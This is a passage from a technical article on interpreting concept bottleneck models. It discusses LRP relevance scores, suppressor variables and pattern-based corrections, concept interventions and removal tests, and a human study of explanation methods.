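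| Network without concept training | about 30–40% | about 30–40% |
| Concept model, class-level hands | low for most cards | varies |

Concept bottleneck models can therefore learn to use the right part of the image when the annotations are accurate and the concepts occur in many combinations. With class-level hands, relevance clearly fell on the right pixels only for the four of clubs and the four of spades. The five of clubs also had a high share of its relevance on its own card, but the maps for the five of diamonds and the ten of hearts highlighted that card too. A high share for one concept is weak evidence that the model uses the right pixels for it unless the other concepts have different maps.

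For the chest X-rays, Furby and colleagues compared heatmaps with outlines drawn by radiologists. Even the highest average share of positive relevance inside the outlines was just under 40%, and the share of negative relevance was almost the same. Models trained on the original annotations produced different maps for different concepts, whereas the class-level models highlighted similar areas for all of them. If the scores for two diseases depend on the same pixels, a label layer can give them opposite signs even though the encoder has detected only one visual cue.

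Heatmaps can mislead by highlighting features that were uninformative in training. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers on three versions of a set of cat and dog photographs. In the first, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had a translucent watermark, so it was informative. In the second, half of each had it, and in the third, none did. LRP and the other methods tested highlighted the watermark in test images in all three cases. The presence of a watermark in a test image explained more than 45% of the variation in the relative importance of that area, while whether it had been informative in training explained at most 3%.

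Visual prominence alone is unlikely to explain Furby's card results, because the relevance moves to a different card when only the concept changes. It is a greater concern for the bird maps, where the eye is often the most prominent feature regardless of the concept.

### Correcting for suppressors

Haufe and colleagues propose replacing each weight with the covariance between the input and the model's output, which they call a pattern. For a concept value $a_i$ and a class score $s_c$, it is

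$$q_i = \mathrm{Cov}(a_i, s_c)$$

The pattern measures whether the concept tends to be higher when the class score is higher. In the example with warm and cool light, the pattern is zero for the yellow leg, because the class score doesn't depend on the light. In the oriole table, it is +0.55 for the yellow belly and +0.39 for the yellow throat, so the throat's sign now matches its association with orioles.

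PatternAttribution, which Kindermans and colleagues introduced in 2018, builds this idea into relevance propagation. It estimates which part of each input varies with the output and treats the rest as a distractor. As Wilming and colleagues show, on a linear layer the relevance of an input is then proportional to

$$w_i\, q_i$$

The yellow leg gets −1 × 0 = 0, as intended. But the yellow throat gets −0.69 × 0.39, or about −0.27, because the formula still multiplies by the negative weight. PatternAttribution removes pure suppressors but doesn't correct the reversed sign of a concept that is informative on its own. On a single linear layer, it also divides relevance in the same proportions for every photograph, like Furby's percentages.

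Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025) report in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* that PatternAttribution has had trouble in deeper networks with non-linear tests that contain suppressors. Their method, PatternLocal, first approximates the model with a linear one around the image being explained, then computes a pattern from similar training examples. In a test with two informative inputs and a suppressor, it reduced the suppressor's importance to almost zero, while LIME, SHAP and gradients did not. In *Correcting misinterpretations of additive models*, Clark, Wilming and colleagues (2025) extend patterns to models that add up a separate curve for each input.

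### Should relevance describe the model or the birds?

A strong reply to the criticism of suppressors is that relevance is supposed to describe the model. In the light example, the label layer does subtract the leg's score. Changing that score from 3 to 0 in the first photograph would raise the class score from 2 to 5. A map that gave the yellow leg zero relevance would not show this effect.

Some of the critics accept part of this reply. Gjølbye and colleagues fit their patterns to the model's output rather than the true label, because using the label "would explain the task, not the model". In *Explainable AI needs formalization*, Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024) grant that a developer may just want to know which inputs a model uses, for instance to remove the unused ones. The reply also justifies using LRP-0 to check a label layer's arithmetic, or to find which concept values raised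 and lowered a particular class score.

For pixels, the reply needs more support, since the results of Clark and colleagues (2026) suggest that heatmaps depend little on what a model has learned. Their evidence isn't conclusive, though. The classifier trained without watermarks became less accurate when most dog images and few cat images had one, so the watermark did affect its output, and some relevance there was justified. They also discarded the signs of the relevances before comparing the heatmaps. Their results don't cast doubt on LRP-0 on a linear label layer, where the relevances are exact.

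The reply doesn't justify drawing conclusions about the birds from the model. *Explainable AI needs formalization* discusses a well-known example from LIME's developers, in which a model predicts flu and the explanation lists "no fatigue" as evidence against flu. A doctor can then compare the list with medical knowledge to decide whether to trust the prediction. But if an entry is there only because it cancels noise, the doctor might reject a good model or learn something false about flu. A birdwatcher who checks a strip against a field guide takes the same risk.

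Haufe and colleagues also consider a hiring model with a non-zero weight on a protected attribute, such as sex. The model may be using the attribute to predict job performance, or it may be removing the attribute's influence from another input. The yellow leg similarly removes the light's influence from another input. If a developer saw the leg's score of −3, decided that leg colour was irrelevant to the species and deleted the concept, the classifier would depend on the light. With the belly's weight unchanged, it would misclassify two of the four photographs.

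## How can a signed score be tested by changing concepts?

In a concept bottleneck model, a user can check a concept's relevance by changing its value and recomputing the class score. If a concept has a relevance of −3, removing its contribution should raise the class score by 3, and on a linear label layer, setting its value to zero does exactly that. But most people would want to change the concept from "present" to "absent", which is not the same as setting it to zero if the layer receives raw scores.

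### Setting a concept to present or absent

Koh and colleagues simulated an expert who supplies the true value of a concept. For knee X-rays, they replaced the model's predicted value with the true one and recomputed the arthritis grade, which ranges from 0 to 3. Correcting two concepts reduced the root-mean-square error in the grade from above 0.4 to about 0.3.

As *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes, interventions on bird models that pass on raw scores change the input to the sigmoid, and no finite input gives an output of exactly 1. This is why Koh and colleagues used the 95th percentile of the training scores for "present" and the 5th for "absent". They changed related concepts together, so one answer about the wing's colour set "red wing", "black wing" and the other wing colours at once. If the photograph didn't show a part of the bird, they left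 its concepts unchanged.

The score at a given percentile depends on how common the concept is. The rarest of the 112 bird concepts occur in ten of the 200 species, or about 5% of the photographs. Even if the encoder scores every bird that has the concept above every bird that lacks it, the 95th percentile falls at the border between the two groups. Setting such a concept to "present" could therefore give it a raw score near zero.

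### When the effect equals the relevance

Suppose we change concept i from $a_i$ to $a_i'$ and leave the others alone. On a linear label layer, the bias and all the other terms cancel, and the class score drops by

$$E_i = w_{ic}\,(a_i - a_i') = R_i\left(1 - \frac{a_i'}{a_i}\right)$$

where $R_i = a_i w_{ic}$ is the LRP-0 relevance, starting from the class score. (The second form requires $a_i$ not to be zero.) The drop equals the relevance if the new value is zero. If the new value has the opposite sign to the old one, the drop has the same sign as the relevance but is larger. If the new value is more extreme in the same direction, the drop has the opposite sign.

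The next table applies this to the bird with four concepts, whose class score is 4. The last two columns use invented percentile values of 6 for "present" and −9 for "absent". A negative drop means the score rises.

| Concept | Raw score | Relevance | Drop if set to 0 | Drop if the sign is reversed | Drop if set to "present" | Drop if set to "absent" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow belly | 4 | +8 | 8 | 16 | −4 | 26 |
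| Striped wing | 3 | +3 | 3 | 6 | −3 | 12 |
| Hooked bill | −5 | +5 | 5 | 10 | 11 | −4 |
| Blue crown | −8 | −12 | −12 | −24 | −21 | 1.5 |

Changing the yellow belly concept from 4 to −4 lowers the class score by 16, twice the concept's relevance of 8. The relevance covers only the change from 4 to zero, and going from zero to −4 lowers the score by another 8.

Switching concepts can also rank them differently than relevance does. The blue crown has the largest relevance in magnitude, but switching it to "present" changes the class score by 21 points, while switching the yellow belly to "absent" changes it by 26. Even when an expert confirms the model's prediction that the belly is yellow, the concept's raw score goes from 4 to 6 and the class score rises by 4.

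With sigmoid outputs, the test is simpler for present concepts because zero means "absent", so the drop from removing a concept equals its relevance. Absent concepts have relevance close to zero whatever their weight, so their relevance is almost useless for predicting the effect of a change.

The test should measure the class score rather than the probability. In the earlier example with classes A and B, the yellow belly had a relevance of −1 for A. Removing it raises A's score by 1, as expected from its relevance, but raises B's score by 3, so A's probability falls from 88% to 50%. Someone who recorded only the probability would mistakenly conclude that the relevance had the wrong sign.

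This experiment could also test the reversed bird maps. In the sequential model's map of the Baltimore oriole, the yellow belly has a relevance of −0.1321, with a starting relevance of 1. If LRP-0 produced that number and the oriole's score was positive, setting the belly's raw score to zero should raise the oriole's score by 13.21%. If the score falls instead, the yellow belly supported it and the blue segment is misleading. On a linear layer, this test gives the same result as multiplying the value by the weight, but it only requires running the label layer and works even when there is no single weight to look up.

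### Removing concepts one after another

Researchers often test a whole ranking at once by removing the concepts in order of importance and recording the output after each step. Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023), in *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation*, worked out which methods do best on such tests. Their concepts come from decomposing a classifier's hidden activations, without human labels. If the decomposition is at the last hidden layer, the class score is

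$$s = b + \sum_i u_i\,(V_i^{\top} W)$$

where $u_i$ is how strongly concept i is active, $V_i$ is its direction in the hidden layer, and W holds the weights to the class. The term in brackets is effectively the concept's weight, so this has the same form as a linear label layer.

Fel and colleagues derived what each importance method returns in this case:

| Method | Score for concept i |
|---|---|
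| Gradient times input | value times weight |
| Occlusion, which sets one concept to zero | value times weight |
| Integrated gradients from zero | proportional to value times weight |
| RISE, which averages the output over random masks | half of value times weight, plus a constant |
| Gradient, SmoothGrad | weight only |
| VarGrad, the variance of the gradient | zero |

They give integrated gradients a factor of one half, but the standard formula gives the full product. They proved that the first four methods get the best possible results on three tests. Two of the tests remove or add concepts in order of importance. The third removes random sets of concepts and correlates the drop in the score with the set's total importance. When importance is value times weight, each drop equals that total, so the correlation is 1.

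A method can rank concepts perfectly and still give some of them the wrong sign. For the four-concept bird, RISE would give each concept half the sum of the class score, 4, and the concept's own contribution. The blue crown, which contributes −12, would get (4 − 12)/2 = −4, but a concept contributing −3 would get (4 − 3)/2 = +0.5. Adding the same constant to every score doesn't change rankings or correlations, so none of the three tests would detect the wrong sign.

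The tests also favour methods that use the same reference value as the test. The next table shows the results of removing the four concepts in three different orders, first by setting them to zero and then by setting them to −8, which means "absent". Removing concepts in the order given by a good ranking of support for the class should keep the class score low.

| New value | Order of removal | Class score after 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 removals |
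|---|---|---|
| 0 | By relevance: belly, bill, wing, crown | 4, −4, −9, −12, 0 |
| 0 | By weight: belly, crown, wing, bill | 4, −4, 8, 5, 0 |
| −8 | By relevance: belly, bill, wing, crown | 4, −20, −17, −28, −28 |
| −8 | By relevance against "absent": belly, wing, crown, bill | 4, −20, −31, −31, −28 |

Ranking concepts by ordinary relevance gives the best removal order when removing a concept sets its value to zero, but not when it sets the value to one that represents the concept's absence. Fel and colleagues prefer a decomposition whose concept values are never negative, and for such values zero sensibly represents removal. On a label layer of raw scores, a perfect result would show only that the ranking and the test both used zero.

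Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2023), in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, tested relevance inside an ordinary image classifier. Their method, concept relevance propagation, extends LRP to the filters of a hidden layer, each of which responds to some visual pattern. When LRP highlighted a watermark in a photograph of a safe, they identified the 20 most relevant filters in that region, set them to zero one after another, and recorded the model's confidence in four classes. The filters helped the model recognise the safe but weren't decisive, so it must also have used other features. In this case, positive relevance correctly identified features that supported the class, but it didn't show that the label depended on them.

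Achtibat and colleagues also interpret negative relevance as evidence against a class. Filters for round buttons had positive relevance for "remote control" and negative relevance for "laptop", while a filter for keyboard layouts had roughly the opposite pattern. The same kind of removal could test this interpretation. If the round-button filters count against "laptop", setting them to zero for a photograph of a laptop should raise that class's score. Checking the class's probability would show whether the filters also make it less likely.

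### Which concepts are worth correcting?

A person with time to check only a few concepts might start with the ones with the highest relevance. *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* (Shin, Jo and colleagues, 2023) compares a score similar to relevance with several alternatives. In the table, $a_i$ is the predicted value of concept i, between 0 and 1, $c_i$ is its true value, $f_c$ is the output for class c, and p is the predicted label probabilities. H measures the uncertainty of a set of probabilities, and D how far one set differs from another.

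| What the method looks for | Score for concept i |
|---|---|
| Uncertain concept | $1/\lvert a_i - 0.5\rvert$ |
| Large contribution to the outputs | $\sum_c \left\lvert a_i\, \partial f_c/\partial a_i \right\rvert$ |
| Large expected change in the label probabilities | $(1-a_i)\,D(p_{i=0}\Vert p) + a_i\,D(p_{i=1}\Vert p)$ |
| Large expected fall in label uncertainty | $H(p) - (1-a_i)\,H(p_{i=0}) - a_i\,H(p_{i=1})$ |
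| Large concept error | $\lvert a_i - c_i\rvert$ |

The paper prints the fourth score with the opposite sign, which doesn't fit its name. The last score requires the true concept values, so it is used only for comparison.

On a linear label layer, the contribution score is $\lvert a_i\rvert \sum_c \lvert w_{ic}\rvert$, the sum of the absolute values of the concept's LRP-0 relevances over all classes. It measures how much the outputs depend on the concept's current value, not how much correcting that value would help. Suppose two concepts each have absolute weights that add up to 10, with predicted values of 0.98 and 0.45. Their contribution scores are 9.8 and 4.5. If the first concept is present, correcting it changes the outputs by a total of only 0.2. Correcting the second changes them by 4.5 if it is absent or 5.5 if it is present. The contribution score also ranks a concept with a value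 near zero last, even if the model has missed an important feature.

Shin and colleagues tested the methods on the bird photographs, on SkinCon, which has 3,230 images of skin disease, and on synthetic data. On the birds, correcting 20 randomly chosen concepts reduced the species error by less than 4 percentage points, while correcting the 20 most uncertain ones reduced it by more than 16. Halving the error took 43 corrections in random order, but 12 when the most uncertain concepts were corrected first. On SkinCon, choosing concepts by the expected change in label probabilities worked best, though the advantage over random choice was smaller than on the birds.

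Nearly all the methods beat random choice when the expert corrected one concept at a time. The contribution score no longer beat it when the expert corrected related concepts together. To halve the error, the expert then had to correct 11 of the 28 groups when they were chosen at random and 7 when they were chosen by uncertainty. Shin and colleagues suspect that averaging the scores within a group loses useful information. In the synthetic data, the contribution score worked better when most concepts were absent, because only a few concepts then determined the label.

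Changing the concepts directly takes so little time that there is little reason to use relevance as a faster substitute. The expected-change score runs the label layer 2k + 2 times for k concepts, or 226 times for the 112 bird concepts. At the 0.03 milliseconds per run that Shin and colleagues measured, that takes about 7 milliseconds, compared with about 0.7 seconds for a person to annotate one concept.

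*Concept Labels Are Not Enough* (2025) adds a test with deliberately wrong concept values. If a label depends on the concepts, correct values should improve it and wrong values should make it worse. With entirely wrong values, a model called LDCBM lost more accuracy than a concept embedding model, which represents each concept as a vector of numbers. The paper interprets this as a sign that LDCBM's label depends more on the concepts, but also considers that LDCBM's bottleneck may simply have a larger capacity.

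Replacing predicted concept values with the true ones doesn't always reduce a model's error, either. It slightly increased the error in one of Koh and colleagues' knee models, where joint training had put little emphasis on the concepts. The error rose because the model's concept values no longer matched the concepts' names, which could happen even if relevance described the model's arithmetic perfectly.

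### When the effect depends on other concepts

With a ReLU between two linear layers, setting a concept to zero still subtracts exactly its LRP-0 relevance from the score, as long as the layers have no biases and the same hidden units stay on. The earlier network computed 2A − 3B, where unit A added the yellow belly to twice the striped wing and unit B added the yellow belly to the hooked bill. For the second bird, the yellow belly had a relevance of −4, so setting it to zero raises the class score by 4, from 5 to 9.

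If a unit switches on or off, a concept's relevance no longer matches the change in class score when the concept is removed. The first bird's hooked bill had zero relevance, but setting its value to zero turns B on and lowers the class score from 20 to 8. The direction of an effect can also depend on the size of the change. Raising the first bird's yellow belly from 4 to 5 raises the score from 20 to 22, but raising it to 8 turns B on and lowers the score to 19.

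Furby's playing cards show why a label part might need such interactions. Consider four hands that each contain the two of spades:

| Other two cards | Type of hand |
|---|---|
| Seven of hearts, seven of clubs | Pair |
| King of hearts, king of clubs | Pair |
| Seven of hearts, king of clubs | High card |
| King of hearts, seven of clubs | High card |

The two pairs together contain the same cards as the two high-card hands. If each card is encoded as 0 or 1, a linear layer must give both groups the same total for "pair" minus "high card". Classifying all four hands correctly would require a positive total for the pairs and a negative total for the high-card hands, so no choice of weights can do it.

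A hidden layer solves this by counting. Let n be the number of sevens in the hand, and let part of the score for "pair" be

$$\max(0,\,n-1) - 3\max(0,\,n-2)$$

The effect of the seven of hearts then depends on the other two cards:

| Other cards | Score with the seven of hearts | Score without it | Effect of the card |
|---|---|---|---|
| No other seven | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One other seven | 1 | 0 | +1 |
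| Two other sevens | −1 | 1 | −2 |

LRP-0 gives the same three effects when its denominators include the biases. Each signed score is right for its own hand, but whether the seven of hearts favours "pair" depends on the other cards. It completes a pair when there is one other seven, and turns a pair into three of a kind when there are two.

The relevance scores don't add up to the concepts' joint effect either. In a hand with two sevens, each seven has a relevance of +1, but removing both lowers the score by only 1 because removing either one already breaks the pair. Testing this requires changing the cards separately and together.

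### Combinations that never occurred in training

Removing a card also leaves a hand of two, and adding one makes a hand of four. Furby's models were trained only on images of three cards. They still return a score for these other hands, but nothing in training made that score sensible. A better test would swap one card for another, which means changing two concepts at once.

Bird concepts have the same problem. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) explains that the bird dataset splits a property such as wing colour into separate yes-or-no concepts for red, brown and other colours. Setting "brown wing" to absent without setting another colour to present describes a bird whose wing has no colour. Koh and colleagues avoided this by changing a whole group of concepts together, but even a sensible change of colour can produce a combination that matches none of the 200 species.

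In an experiment by Shin and colleagues, such combinations raised the species error to more than seven times its original level. They selected bird photographs for which the model had predicted every concept correctly, so further corrections should have had no effect. They then followed a common practice of setting concepts to zero if the relevant part of the bird wasn't visible. If a black tern's wing is hidden, for instance, setting "black wing" to zero gives the label layer the same input as a wing that isn't black. The layer had learned to predict each species from its complete list of concepts, including those for parts that a photograph doesn't show.

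Changing a concept to match the photograph can be just as harmful. Most black terns in the dataset have black underparts, but some have white ones. Class-level annotation labels all of their underparts black, so the model may recognise a white-bellied black tern only if it wrongly predicts black underparts. Correcting that prediction to white can make the model predict the wrong species. The experiment would correctly show that "black underparts" supports the label, but this support comes from the species' annotation, not the bird in the photograph.

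When Shin and colleagues trained bird models on the original per-image annotations, correcting concepts chosen at random or by uncertainty increased the error. Starting with the concepts that had the largest errors helped, but only for about the first ten corrections. On SkinCon, corrections increased the error in all the sequentially and jointly trained models. These models may have relied on extra information in the predicted values, which is lost when a value is corrected to 0 or 1.

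Changing one concept accurately measures how the label layer responds, but the change may not be one that could occur in a real bird. It is safer to change one real training example's concept list into another's, but this usually changes several concepts at once, so the effect can't be attributed to a single concept.

### Testing relevance without changing a concept

Another approach checks whether the concepts' relevance is informative across many inputs, without changing the concepts. *Localizing predictive concepts encoded in neural representations via hierarchical testing* does this for a network that predicts how accessible stretches of DNA are in 12 types of zebrafish cell. For each hidden unit, it computes a signed relevance for every cell type and subtracts the unit's average over the cell types. Relevances of 3, 1 and 2 for three cell types would become +1, −1 and 0, so a unit that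 supports every cell type can still get a negative number for one it supports less than average.

The method then predicts both a unit's relevance and the measured accessibility from the relevances of the other units in the layer. If the two prediction errors are correlated, the unit's relevance contains information about accessibility that the other units' relevances don't. To limit false findings, the method groups similar units into a tree, tests large groups first, and splits a group only if it passes the test.

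In a simulation with 32 units, the test kept the chance of any false finding near the intended 5%. Choosing the units with the largest average absolute relevance included at least one uninformative unit in almost every run and found only about half of the informative ones. When two units detected patterns that usually occurred together, the test often identified the pair but couldn't determine which of the two mattered. In the DNA network, the test selected 112 of 352 units.

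Bird concepts that always occur together would probably cause the same difficulty. The method might show that "yellow belly" and "yellow throat" are informative as a group without being able to separate them. It also doesn't confirm that a negative relevance has the right sign, because its test statistic uses the absolute value of the correlation. And because the method doesn't change any concepts, it can't show how changing one would affect the label.

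### Can people use the scores?

Koh et al. and Shin et al. both simulated the expert by copying in annotations. They therefore tested how models respond to corrections, but not whether people can tell from an explanation which correction to make.

Achtibat and colleagues tested five explanation methods on people, with 25 participants for each method. They trained one image classifier to rely on a black border around the image and another to ignore it. Participants saw explanations and had to say whether the border had affected the prediction.

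| Explanation | Correct when the border mattered | Correct when it didn't |
|---|---|---|
| Concept relevance propagation with example images | 89.1% | 72.6% |
| Grad-CAM | 74.9% | 52.6% |
| Integrated gradients | 53.7% | 49.7% |

Guessing would give 50%. Participants who saw integrated gradients were the most confident, at about 77%, but did little better than guessing. Those who saw concept relevance did best but rated their explanations the least clear. So how clear an explanation seems is a poor guide to whether people understand it.

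The study supports showing people concepts along with heatmaps, but it didn't test whether they understand signed concept scores. Participants only had to decide whether the border mattered, not whether it raised or lowered a class's score. A suitable test could show them "blue crown, predicted absent: −12" and ask whether the class score would rise or fall if the model predicted that a blue crown was present, with "rise" as the correct answer.
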